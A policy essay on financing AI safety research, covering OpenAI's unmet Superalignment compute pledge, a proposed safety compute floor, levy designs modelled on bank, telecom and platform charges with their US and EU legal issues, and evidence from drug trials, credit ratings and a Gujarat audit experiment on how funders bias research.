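OpenAI had made a narrower promise three months before Bengio and colleagues released their paper. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a researcher, would lead the team. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

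The promise was smaller than 20% of OpenAI's computing power each year, because it covered only what the company had secured by July 2023. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power then and 1,000 units three years later. If it kept 20 units on the problem throughout, they would make up 2% of the later total. If it spread the 20 units over four years, the five units a year would make up 0.5%. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team which calculation applied, and that OpenAI could have left most of the commitment until the fourth year.

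About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. The team drew on the company's ordinary computing budget, which managers reviewed every quarter, and they routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. The team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

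In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Leike wrote publicly that his group had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about when the shortages began. Most said the problem worsened after Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start. But Leike's public account supports their main claim.

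OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI's safety work had to keep improving as the stakes rose. They favoured testing models then under development over theoretical work on how to control future ones. Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI would merge the team into its broader research.

In a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), the senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment. OpenAI replied that it would, over multiple years, and that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company. The original announcement partly supports this answer, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also dedicated the computing power to aligning superintelligent systems and described the safety of current products as additional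 work. If it now counts ordinary product safety towards the 20%, it has loosened the promise. The four years end in July 2027, and outsiders cannot check the result without figures on how OpenAI divides its computing power.

The episode is stronger evidence against voluntary promises than against in-house research. According to Kahn's sources, once Sutskever was gone, nobody on the team had enough influence to win arguments over chips. A legal minimum with a clear definition and an auditor would have helped the team in those arguments, but it might not have saved the team. OpenAI could have met a general safety requirement by testing its current models, as Altman and Brockman preferred, and still stopped most of its research on controlling future ones.

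### The safety compute floor

The AI Futures Project proposed a more enforceable rule in August 2026. Its safety compute floor is a share of the computing power that a company has now, so the requirement grows with the company. Outside auditors with extensive access to the company's systems would check that it complied. The floor would work as follows:

1. The government sets a low floor at first, such as 5% of computing power. The level should be low enough to be tolerable even if companies in effect spent all of it on making their models more capable.
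2. A company publishes the results of everything it runs on this computing power. It also publishes the code, apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
3. Safety researchers who want to keep something else private apply to the auditors, who can see the full records and approve redactions case by case. The auditors must still ensure that the company publishes any progress in capabilities.
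4. The government adjusts these rules until the work produces progress in safety without too much in capabilities. It then raises the floor, perhaps to 25%.

Publication is meant to spare the regulator from having to separate safety research from capability research. A company knows far more about its experiments than a regulator does, so the regulator can more easily check whether the work was published than what it was for. The AI Futures Project also expects publication to discourage cheating, because a company that used the floor for capability research would pay for all the computing power but share the benefits with all its competitors.

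This incentive has a weakness, because the company has to use the computing power for something. A capability experiment might be worth $100 million to the company if it stayed secret, but only $20 million if competitors could use the results too. The company would prefer to run it outside the floor. If it has no room there, it may still run the experiment inside the floor instead of a safety project worth $5 million to it.

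The AI Futures Project's wider plan for slowing AI development could create this situation. The group suggests that, once AI can fully automate software engineering, companies devote 70% of their computing power to serving customers and 25% to the safety floor. That would leave 5% for private capability research. In its projection, the group assumes that work under the floor would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of computing power on capability research. Publication reduces the problem of disguised capability research, but the government would still have to watch for it.

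Requiring a company to publish its safety research would also let others benefit from it and prevent the company from quietly shelving unwelcome results, though the company would still choose which questions to study.

The main drawback of the publication rule is that it could make the research less relevant. A company may not want to use its newest code and algorithms in experiments it has to publish, because competitors would learn from them. Its safety researchers might then have to work with older or simpler systems. If these were little better than the models anyone can download, the company would have given up the main advantage of doing the research in-house. Redactions would help, but each one would require an auditor to make a judgement about a particular project, and the publication rule was supposed to reduce the need for such judgements.

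The AI Futures Project is unsure where to strike this balance and considers another version competitive with its own. In that version, a company could keep its safety research private. Auditors would verify that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. The government would adjust the floor based on that estimate. Researchers could study the newest models freely, but outsiders would learn less, and the regulator would again have to rely on distinguishing safety research from other research, which publication was meant to avoid.

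The group calls its plans tentative and says it developed them in less than a week. It recommends a trial with a floor of about 5–20%, partly to work out the details of the publication rules.

### Should customers or capability research give up the computing power?

A compute floor has to take chips from some other use. Gan models that choice for a single developer, starting from the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which AI systems advance over 18 months from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts. The developer begins with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. If nothing changes, the probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 75%.

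Gan then allows a regulator to move computing power into safety, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. Taking computing power from customers and concentrating it early in the period lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51%. Early safety research helps more because its findings reduce the danger for the rest of the period. Allowing the regulator to cut capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one further percentage point.

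These results depend heavily on how the developer initially divides its computing power. If capability research takes more than about 64% of it, that research becomes the cheaper source of extra safety research, even if customers could later use all the chips it frees. Gan notes that, according to its 2026 accounts, one frontier developer spent at least 73% of its compute budget on uses other than serving paying customers. For a company like that, a floor should probably take computing power from capability research first.

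Gan warns that the numbers describe "a conditional scenario built from risk judgments". The 75% starting probability is an assumption from the AI Futures Project's example, so the model doesn't independently support it. With a starting probability of 25%, the same policy lowers the risk to 14%. The model also has only one developer, which does all the research itself. The fall from 75% to 51% therefore supports giving safety research more computing power, and this would apply equally to outside researchers if they could use that power as effectively as the developer's staff.

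## How would a levy on AI developers be calculated and collected?

A compute floor takes chips away from other uses inside a company. A levy takes money, so the legislature has to choose a base, which is the quantity it charges on, and a rate. It can also add a multiplier that charges riskier companies more:

levy = base × rate × risk multiplier.

A developer with a levy base of $20 billion, such as annual revenue, would owe $100 million at a rate of 0.5%. With a multiplier ranging from 0.75 for the safest companies to 1.5 for the riskiest, it would owe between $75 million and $150 million.

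Governments already charge banks in roughly this way, and their experience offers lessons on how to measure risk, when to stop collecting and who gets to spend the money.

### American deposit insurance

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) sets and collects American banks' premiums. A bank's bill is its assessment base multiplied by a rate that depends on the bank's risk. In 2010, according to the FDIC, the base was domestic deposits with a few exclusions. Congress then required the agency to change it to total assets minus tangible equity, so a bank now pays on roughly all its liabilities, not just its deposits.

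The FDIC's *Historical Information on Assessment Rates* (2024) gives annual rates of 2.5 to 32 basis points for established small banks and 2.5 to 42 for large ones. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a large bank with a base of $100 billion pays between $25 million and $420 million a year.

It took the FDIC decades to reach such a wide range. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) recounts that all banks paid the same rate for nearly 60 years. The first risk-based system, in 1993, sorted banks into nine groups by their capital and examiners' confidential ratings. The safest group paid 23 basis points and the riskiest 31. The FDIC knew that this gap was too small to reflect the differences in risk. But it needed a lot of money to rebuild its fund, most banks were in the safest group, and high premiums might have pushed weak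 banks closer to failure. It later refined its premiums using the records of hundreds of failed banks.

The fund's size also affects the rates. By law, the FDIC has to aim for a fund worth at least 1.35% of insured deposits, and it has chosen a target of 2%. It chose 2% because a staff study of losses since 1950 found that this was the lowest level that would have kept the fund above zero without raising rates during a crisis (Felton, 2025, *Designated Reserve Ratio for 2026*). The fund has never reached that target. In June 2025 it held $145.3 billion, or 1.36% of insured deposits.

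The fund was below its legal minimum in 2022, so the FDIC approved a rate increase of two basis points to help restore it. In June 2026, with the fund above the minimum again, the agency proposed cutting small banks' rates by two basis points, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City.

### The years when most banks paid nothing

A target can also stop collection. From 1996 the law limited the FDIC's power to charge premiums once the fund held 1.25% of insured deposits. Well-capitalised banks with good ratings paid nothing, and for almost ten years they made up more than 95% of insured institutions, according to Garnett and colleagues. The FDIC could apply its risk-based prices only to the rest.

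Soon after premiums were cut almost to zero, Shaffer criticised the cut in *Deposit Insurance Pricing*. He thought the high premiums of the early 1990s had been an overreaction to past losses, and the cut an overreaction in the other direction.

Congress eventually let the FDIC charge every bank again, whatever the fund's level, and the agency set new rates from January 2007 (FDIC, 2006). In an FDIC announcement, its chairman, Sheila Bair, said it was "appropriate for banks to pay something for that benefit". But most banks could offset their whole bill for 2007 with credits for premiums paid years earlier. The next banking crisis, which began in 2008, pushed the fund's balance below zero.

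A research fund has even less reason to stop collecting. Deposit insurers save money for future failures, so their fund can eventually hold enough. A research fund spends its money every year, and a decade without income would close the laboratories that depend on it. Its reserve only needs to cover the grants it has already awarded. A fund that awards $100 million of new three-year grants each year, and pays them in equal annual instalments, still owes $100 million at the end of each year. With that much in reserve, it could pay for every existing project to finish even if its income stopped.

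### The European resolution fund

The EU's Single Resolution Fund can help keep a failing bank operating while the authorities restructure it. Its target is at least 1% of insured deposits in the 21 countries of the EU's banking union. The fund held more than €81 billion at the end of 2025, according to the Single Resolution Board, which manages it. Banks therefore paid no regular contributions in 2026, for the third year in a row. The board will check the fund's level again in early 2027.

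The Single Resolution Board calculated contributions in the opposite order from the FDIC while its fund was being built up. It decided how much to raise for the year, then divided that sum among the banks. A bank's share depended on its liabilities, excluding its own capital and covered deposits, and on a risk multiplier between 0.8 and 1.5. The smallest banks paid fixed amounts. The build-up period ended in December 2023, according to the board's *2026 SRF contributions cycle*.

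If a levy must raise a fixed total, a risk multiplier that lowers one developer's payment raises what the others owe. Suppose two AI developers each have a base of $20 billion, and one has a multiplier of 0.75 and the other 1.5. At a fixed rate of 0.5%, they pay $75 million and $150 million, and the fund receives $225 million. If the government instead wants exactly $200 million, they pay about $67 million and $133 million.

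The European method divides a set total among the companies, which makes the fund's income predictable, but companies can predict their bills more easily under a fixed rate. New York's new charge on frontier developers also divides a total, the cost of administering the state's AI law. When there are few payers, one company's departure can noticeably raise the others' bills. If five developers share a $100 million bill equally and one leaves, the other four each pay $25 million instead of $20 million.

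Banks have also challenged the European calculation. Each bank's multiplier depended partly on how the bank compared with others, whose data were confidential, so no bank could fully check its own bill. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the board's decision on a German bank's 2017 contribution because the board had not explained it adequately. This problem would be worse with a handful of AI developers, because any explanation of one company's score could reveal something about its rivals.

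### The British bank levy

Britain has charged a levy on banks' balance sheets since 2011. Under the *Finance Act 2011*, a bank adds up its chargeable equity and liabilities, leaves out the first £20 billion, separates short-term from long-term funding, and applies a different rate to each. The current rates are 0.10% for liabilities due within a year and 0.05% for longer-term liabilities and equity, according to *Bank levy*, a guide from the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster. A bank with £50 billion in each category after the £20 billion deduction would pay £75 million.

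This is a much simpler way to price risk than the FDIC's, because nobody has to judge how well the bank's managers are doing. The levy charges short-term funding at twice the rate of longer-term funding because lenders can withdraw it quickly in a panic.

The government has had more trouble with the base. It overestimated the amount it could tax, and then the base shrank faster than forecasters expected. To make up for lost receipts, the government raised the short-term rate several times, from 0.05% at the start to 0.21% in April 2015, before cutting it again. It also stopped charging British banks on their overseas business in 2021. An AI levy could face the opposite problem. Developers' revenue and spending have been growing so fast that a rate set one year could raise far more than the legislature intended the next.

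The Office for Budget Responsibility expected Britain's bank levy to raise £1.4 billion in 2025–26. The money goes into general revenue rather than a fund for failing banks, and HMRC's *PAYE and corporate tax receipts from the banking sector* (2025) counts it alongside banks' other taxes. A separate charge on financial institutions, the Bank of England Levy, pays part of the central bank's operating costs. A government can therefore collect from the same industry with or without earmarking the money.

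### What AI regulators can't copy from banking

Deposit insurance premiums fund a defined payout after a bank fails, whereas a research levy would pay for knowledge of uncertain value. The FDIC can measure its fund against the deposits it insures, but AI has no equivalent total and no long record of catastrophes from which to estimate losses. A legislature would have to set the size of a research fund another way, for instance by estimating how many good projects lack money.

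An AI developer's risk is also harder to price than a bank's. Regulators have no agreed equivalent of a capital ratio or an examiner's rating, and several obvious substitutes would give developers bad incentives. If the multiplier depended on the danger ratings that companies give their own models, a company would pay more for giving an honest warning. If it depended on reported incidents, a company could save money by not looking for them. Independent evaluators could set the multiplier instead, but they would be under a lot of pressure, since their verdict could be worth $75 million a year to the developer in the example at the start of this section.

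Charging every developer the same rate would probably be a better start than varying the rate by risk. A flat rate makes careful companies subsidise careless ones, but rates based on an inaccurate measure of risk could do the same while appearing precise.

The government could then offer small discounts for steps that an auditor can verify. The FDIC's June 2026 proposal includes something similar. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), a trade publication, it would cut large banks' rates by one basis point and give those that would be easier to wind down a further discount of up to one basis point, called a "resolution readiness adjustment". An AI developer might earn a discount by giving outside researchers access to its models before release. An auditor could check whether the researchers got access without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

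### What should the percentage apply to?

The choice of base determines which developers pay most. The table shows what three imaginary companies would pay at a rate of 0.5%. The first owns its data centres, the second rents identical computers from a cloud provider, and the third is a new laboratory that is training a model but has nothing to sell yet.

| Base | Owner | Renter | New laboratory |
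|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 million on $20 billion | $100 million on $20 billion | Nothing |
| Research and development | $50 million on $10 billion | $50 million on $10 billion | $15 million on $3 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $75 million on $15 billion | $1 million on $200 million | $500,000 on $100 million |

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and computers. Rent doesn't count, so the owner pays 75 times as much as the renter, although both train models on the same machines. This flaw is serious because OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on computers rented from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A levy on capital expenditure would fall on the cloud providers, who could pass it on by raising prices for all their customers, including hospitals and shops that have never trained a frontier model.

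Revenue is easier to find, because companies already report it in audited accounts. Britain already bases its Economic Crime Levy on revenue. The levy applies to businesses under anti-money-laundering rules and charges a fixed amount for each revenue band, with nothing due from businesses with revenue below £10.2 million. Under changes described in *Economic Crime Levy*, a government policy paper, a business with British revenue between £500 million and £1 billion pays £500,000. Bands are simple but uneven. A company just above £500 million pays about 0.1% of its revenue, while one just below £1 billion pays about 0.05%.

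The main difficulty with basing an AI levy on revenue is deciding which revenue counts. AI revenue is easy to identify if a company sells only access to its models. But Google also uses AI to improve its search engine and sell advertising, and its accounts can't show how much of that income came from the model. Google would pay too little if the levy covered only direct sales of AI, but if it covered the whole group's revenue, Google would also pay on income from many businesses that have little to do with frontier AI. A company could also train a dangerous model years before it earned anything, as the new laboratory in the table does.

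A levy on research and development spending would cover that laboratory, as well as staff salaries and rented computers. It would also tax safety research unless the law exempted that work, and an exemption would bring back the argument about which work counts as safety. Companies might relabel research as ordinary operating costs to avoid the levy, but many governments give tax relief for research, which gives companies a reason to report a high figure. If the levy used the same definition as the tax relief, a company that hid research from the levy would lose the relief on it.

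### Charging for computing power or chips

A levy on training compute would charge developers according to the number of operations used to train a model. For common kinds of language model, this is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly above the threshold in New York's law. At $10 million for every 10²⁶ operations, its developer would owe $12 million.

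A levy based on the number of operations used in training works equally well for developers who own their computing hardware and those who rent it. But accountants don't normally audit operation counts, so the regulator would need access to technical records. The law would also have to count later training, or a developer could stop just below a threshold and continue training the model under a new name. California's SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and other substantial changes in the total. A harder problem is that training methods keep improving. If a new method halves the operations needed for a given ability, the levy on a model with that ability halves too, even though the model is just as dangerous.

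Compute therefore seems better for deciding who pays than how much they pay. But a compute threshold would need regular updates, because cheaper chips would gradually bring companies whose models are well behind the frontier under the levy.

Chips would be easier to charge for, because a few companies sell most of them. Jones has asked about taxing GPUs to fund safety research. But a charge on sales would miss every chip developers had already bought, giving established companies an advantage over new ones. It would also fall on universities and the safety researchers it was supposed to help, unless they could claim refunds.

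No single base is clearly best. A reasonable combination would use training compute to identify frontier developers, then charge them a percentage of their AI research and development spending, including rent for computers. For computers they own, the base could include annual depreciation, the share of the purchase price that accountants assign to each year. If the owner in the table spent $15 billion on computers that last five years, it would add $3 billion a year to its base. The renter would add its annual rent, so their bills would be much closer.

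### How much could a levy raise?

Even a small levy on the industry's spending would raise a large research budget. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, which cited figures the *Financial Times* compiled after the companies' first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. A levy of 0.05% on $725 billion would raise about $360 million, roughly 35 times New York's budget for implementing its AI law. A levy of 1% would raise about $7 billion.

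These sums overstate what a levy on AI alone would raise from the four companies at those rates, because not all of the spending is for AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, for example, and all four run computers for ordinary services. The sums also leave out frontier developers that rent computing power.

The fund's income could change quickly as well. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, so a 0.05% levy would have raised about $205 million that year and $360 million the next. Income could drop just as fast if investment fell. The legislature could smooth it by charging the levy on each company's average spending over three years, although new companies would then pay little in their first years.

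### Collecting the money

Collection should be cheap because there are so few companies to bill. Each developer could file an annual return based on its audited accounts, pay in quarterly instalments and settle any difference at the end of the year. The law should treat a corporate group as one payer, so that a developer can't avoid the levy by putting its research in one subsidiary and its sales in another.

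Late payment could still be a problem. British banks pay their levy 7 to 16 months after the liability arises, according to the OBR, and full data on their liabilities arrive even later. A research fund that began awarding grants immediately would need a loan or a public grant for its first year.

Foreign developers are harder to charge. Britain's bank levy reaches some foreign groups through their British subsidiaries and branches, and New York makes payment a condition of offering a frontier model in the state. Neither would collect much from a foreign company that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download and has no local office or customers. A levy might also encourage developers to move some research abroad, though a rate of 0.5% would seldom justify the cost of moving a data centre.

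### Reserving the money for safety research

Few proposals to tax AI mention safety research as a use for the money. *The Case for Taxing AI* (2025), an article by Kevin O'Neil of the Rockefeller Foundation, republished by the website Kritik Bakis, is an exception. O'Neil thinks taxes on energy, chips or computing time would be the most practical. As a partial precedent, he cites the 15% fee that the United States charges on sales of certain AI chips to China. He suggests that governments could spend the revenue on AI-related causes, much as America's petrol tax pays for highways and Britain's television licence supports the BBC.

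Safety research is one item on his list, along with electricity grids, worker training, educational technology, open-source models and mental health. He doesn't propose a rate or say how to divide the money. A tax with that many purposes could easily leave safety research with very little, since displaced workers and electricity customers have far more votes than safety researchers.

Even a strict earmark may not increase total funding for safety research. Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on AI safety research from general taxation, then introduces a levy that raises another $100 million. If it cancels the original spending, the levy money still goes to research as the law requires, but the total stays at $100 million. To prevent this, the legislature could make part of the levy conditional on the government maintaining its existing funding, though a later legislature could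 repeal the condition.

In the United States, Congress would not need to approve the money every year. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld permanent funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws money from the Federal Reserve instead of an annual appropriation. The Court held that the Constitution requires only a law that identifies a source of public money and authorises spending it for stated purposes. Congress has also used a standing charge on large financial companies to pay for research through the Office of Financial Research.

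### Can Congress let an agency set the rate?

An American levy would have to survive a legal challenge over who sets it. The closest precedent is the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephone and internet services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay a percentage of their interstate and international revenue, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adjusts the percentage every quarter to cover the fund's costs. A private non-profit company administers the fund and prepares the estimates used to set the percentage.

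In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, opponents of an FCC charge argued that Congress had handed its taxing power to the agency, which had then handed it to a private company. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three in June 2025. Congress had specified whom the FCC should charge and what kinds of service it should support, and had told it to collect an amount "sufficient" for that purpose. The majority read "sufficient" as setting a maximum as well as a minimum, so the FCC could not collect more than the programme needed. It also found that the private company only advised the FCC, which made the final decision.

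An AI safety levy could copy much of this. The law could define the developers and the research it covers, let an independent board propose a budget, and have a federal agency approve the rate. If a private board set the rate itself, the levy would be harder to defend in court. Because it is harder to say how much safety research is "sufficient" than what rural telephone service costs, Congress would be wise to set a maximum rate, even though the Court did not require one. The FDIC has worked within such limits. Under rules it cited in 2011, its board could move rates no more than three basis points from the standard schedule.

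The fund is another example of the risk of levying a shrinking base. As the telephone revenue it relies on declined, the companies' contribution rate rose from under 10% in the early 2000s to more than 35% in 2025.

### Can developers refuse to pay for their critics?

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people pay for speech they disagree with. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), a mushroom company objected to a compulsory charge that mostly paid for advertisements for mushrooms in general. The company wanted to tell customers that its own mushrooms were better. The Supreme Court ruled in its favour because the charge existed mainly to pay for advertising and wasn't part of a wider system of regulation.

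Four years later, in *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association*, the Court upheld a charge of one dollar per head of cattle to fund beef advertisements. Congress and the agriculture secretary had set the message, and the secretary had final approval of the wording. The Court therefore treated the advertisements as the government's own speech, which people can't refuse to fund merely because they disagree with it.

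A safety fund would pay for research rather than slogans, but researchers publish their findings, and a developer might object to financing papers in which they call its models dangerous or recommend a law against them. A public institute could rely on *Johanns* if officials controlled its reports. An independent fund would have more difficulty relying on it because its researchers could publish without government approval, which is one of the main reasons to create such a fund.

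The levy's defenders would still have good arguments in court. The fund could exclude advertising and lobbying, and judge applications on their scientific merit, whatever conclusions the researchers might reach. In *Board of Regents v. Southworth* (2000), the Court let a public university use compulsory student fees to support student groups, as long as it distributed the money without favouring any viewpoint. Making the levy part of a wider law on AI safety would also help. These precedents concern mushrooms, cattle and student groups, so nobody can be sure how a court would apply them to an AI research levy.

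### The EU's fee on large platforms

The European Commission charges very large online platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them under the Digital Services Act. It divides that cost partly by how many people in the EU use each service. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income from the previous year, so a company that made a loss that year pays nothing. A similar cap on an AI levy would exempt any frontier developer that made a loss, however large the developer was.

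Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills, and the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions in September 2025. The Commission had put its method for counting users in the decisions that set each company's bill. The Court held that the method was an essential part of the fee and so belonged in a delegated act, a more formal kind of rule that the European Parliament and national governments can block. The Court did not object to the principle of a fee.

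The Court kept the fees in force for up to 12 months while the Commission corrected the mistake, so Meta and TikTok didn't get their money back immediately. A Commission spokesperson called the problem purely procedural and said the Commission would adopt a delegated act and issue new decisions. Lawmakers could avoid this kind of dispute over an AI levy by putting the base and the method of measuring it in the main law. A European levy that paid for research as well as supervision would probably be harder to pass, because EU tax measures generally need the agreement of all 27 member governments.

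## Does paying through a common pool make research and audits more independent?

When developers pay a levy into a common pool, the people who study their models no longer get money from them directly. This removes one reason to please a developer. But the developer still controls access to its unreleased models, and could withdraw that access from a researcher who publishes something unwelcome. How much a pool helps therefore depends on how developers were influencing the results.

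### Five channels of influence

Suppose a company offers to pay for a university study of whether its new model deceives users. The company can pick a team it expects to be lenient. It can steer the study towards deception in customer service and away from deception during safety tests. It decides which versions of the model and which internal records the team sees. Its contract may let it delay or block publication. It can also decline to fund the team again, and that possibility may affect what the team writes even if nobody mentions it.

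| Channel | What a payer can do | What a pool changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the researcher | Hire someone with a reputation for leniency | Closes the channel, if the fund's managers choose |
| Setting the question | Pay only for harmless topics | Closes it, unless the payers control the fund's agenda |
| Controlling data | Withhold models, records or computing power | Leaves it open |
| Vetoing publication | Block or delay a paper under the contract | Ends the payer's veto, though a developer can attach the same condition to access |
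| Renewing the contract | Drop a critic | Protects the critic's income but not the critic's access |

A pool does the most for independence when developers influence the work only by funding it. Theoretical work, or experiments on models that anyone can download, needs little from a developer besides money, so a pool could make it almost fully independent. A pool would help less with an audit of an unreleased model, which depends on the developer at every stage.

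### Evidence from drug trials

Medicine has the most evidence on what happens when a company pays directly for research on its own products. *Cochrane in CORR®: Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Devji and Busse, 2017) reports that in the United States, drug and device makers fund six times as many clinical trials as the federal government. It also reports that sponsors commonly use publication agreements to restrict academic authors' independence.

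Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, was published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The table gives risk ratios, which compare how often something happened in sponsored studies with how often it happened in the others. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

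| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results show that the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

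A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The estimate for harms is too imprecise to use. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for whether products worked and low for conclusions.

The sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received the treatment, and about as good on the other standard checks, such as whether researchers had reported only some of their outcomes. But their conclusions matched their results less often. This suggests that some of the influence comes in when people interpret the findings. Some may also come in earlier, when they choose what to compare. For example, a company can run a well-designed trial of its new drug against a weak dose of a competitor's. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding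 biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the reviewers' possible routes, from framing the question to "spin" in the conclusions.

Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called it "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases results. The comparison can't quite support this, because nobody randomly assigned studies to sponsors. Companies usually abandon drugs that do badly in early tests. If 64% of the drugs in sponsored trials really worked, and only 50% of those in other trials did, the same gap would appear without any bias. Companies may also leave failed trials unpublished. That would be a form of influence, but it would need a different remedy from rigged experiments. The gap between results and conclusions is harder to explain without bias, because choosing better drugs gives an author no reason to overstate the findings.

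The association also varies between fields. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 earlier studies of sponsorship in surgery. Five found a link between sponsorship and positive results, and six did not. Most of the 11 used arbitrary samples, so they don't settle the question either.

For a safety levy, the medical evidence is mainly a reason to be wary of companies paying researchers directly. The reviewers compared sponsored research with research funded in any other way, such as by government grants. They did not test what happens when companies pay into a common fund, and some of the bias might remain if the companies influenced the fund's agenda.

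### When bond issuers pay for their own ratings

Credit ratings are closer to AI audits, because the rating agency judges a product that its customer wants to sell. A company or bank that issues a bond usually pays an agency to estimate the chance that investors will lose money. A poor rating makes the bond harder to sell, and the issuer can take its next bond to another agency.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes two studies that tried to detect the effect of conflicts of interest on credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency that rated collateralised debt obligations,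 securities backed by bundles of loans or bonds. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades.

Both agencies rated the same companies, so the issuer-paid agency was not simply rating safer borrowers. This removes much of the problem with the drug trials. But the results are still observational, and the agencies could have differed in ways other than who paid them.

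American reforms have mostly left the basic arrangement in place, and issuers can still choose who rates them. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to charge for their work upfront, which made it harder for an issuer to pay only for a rating it liked. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate complex securities, but the final law only required the securities regulator to study the idea, and the regulator never created the board.

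### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues ran the best available test of changing who picks and pays an auditor. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The regulator had required outside audits of heavily polluting plants since 1996. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons each year, measure the plant's air and water pollution, and send the regulator a report.

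Under this system, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could ban an auditor for inaccurate reports. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

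The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers left 240 plants under the old rules and put 233, chosen at random, under new ones for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report showed.
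- Engineers from independent colleges returned to a random 20% of the measuring points, usually within a couple of weeks, and took the same readings. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen but not where or when.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

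To score an auditor, the researchers calculated a gap for each pollutant:

gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of the back-check readings.

To score each auditor, the researchers averaged the gaps between the auditor's readings and the back-checks for six water pollutants, did the same for three air pollutants, and then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings exactly matched the back-checks scored zero.

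Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced visits to plants under the old rules. The clearest sign that auditors had made up readings was in the data for airborne particles. Auditors had reported 73% of these plants as just under the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of it. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported about 85% of readings as legal, while back-checks found that 56% were. The new rules cut this 29-point gap by roughly 80%, to about five points. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with auditors placing 39% of plants just under the limit for particles when the true share was 14%.

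Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. This is strong evidence that incentives caused the difference, because an honest firm had no reason to report differently at the two kinds of plant.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL, a research network that runs and promotes randomised trials, reports this as a 28% cut in emissions in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the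 most to fear, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations.

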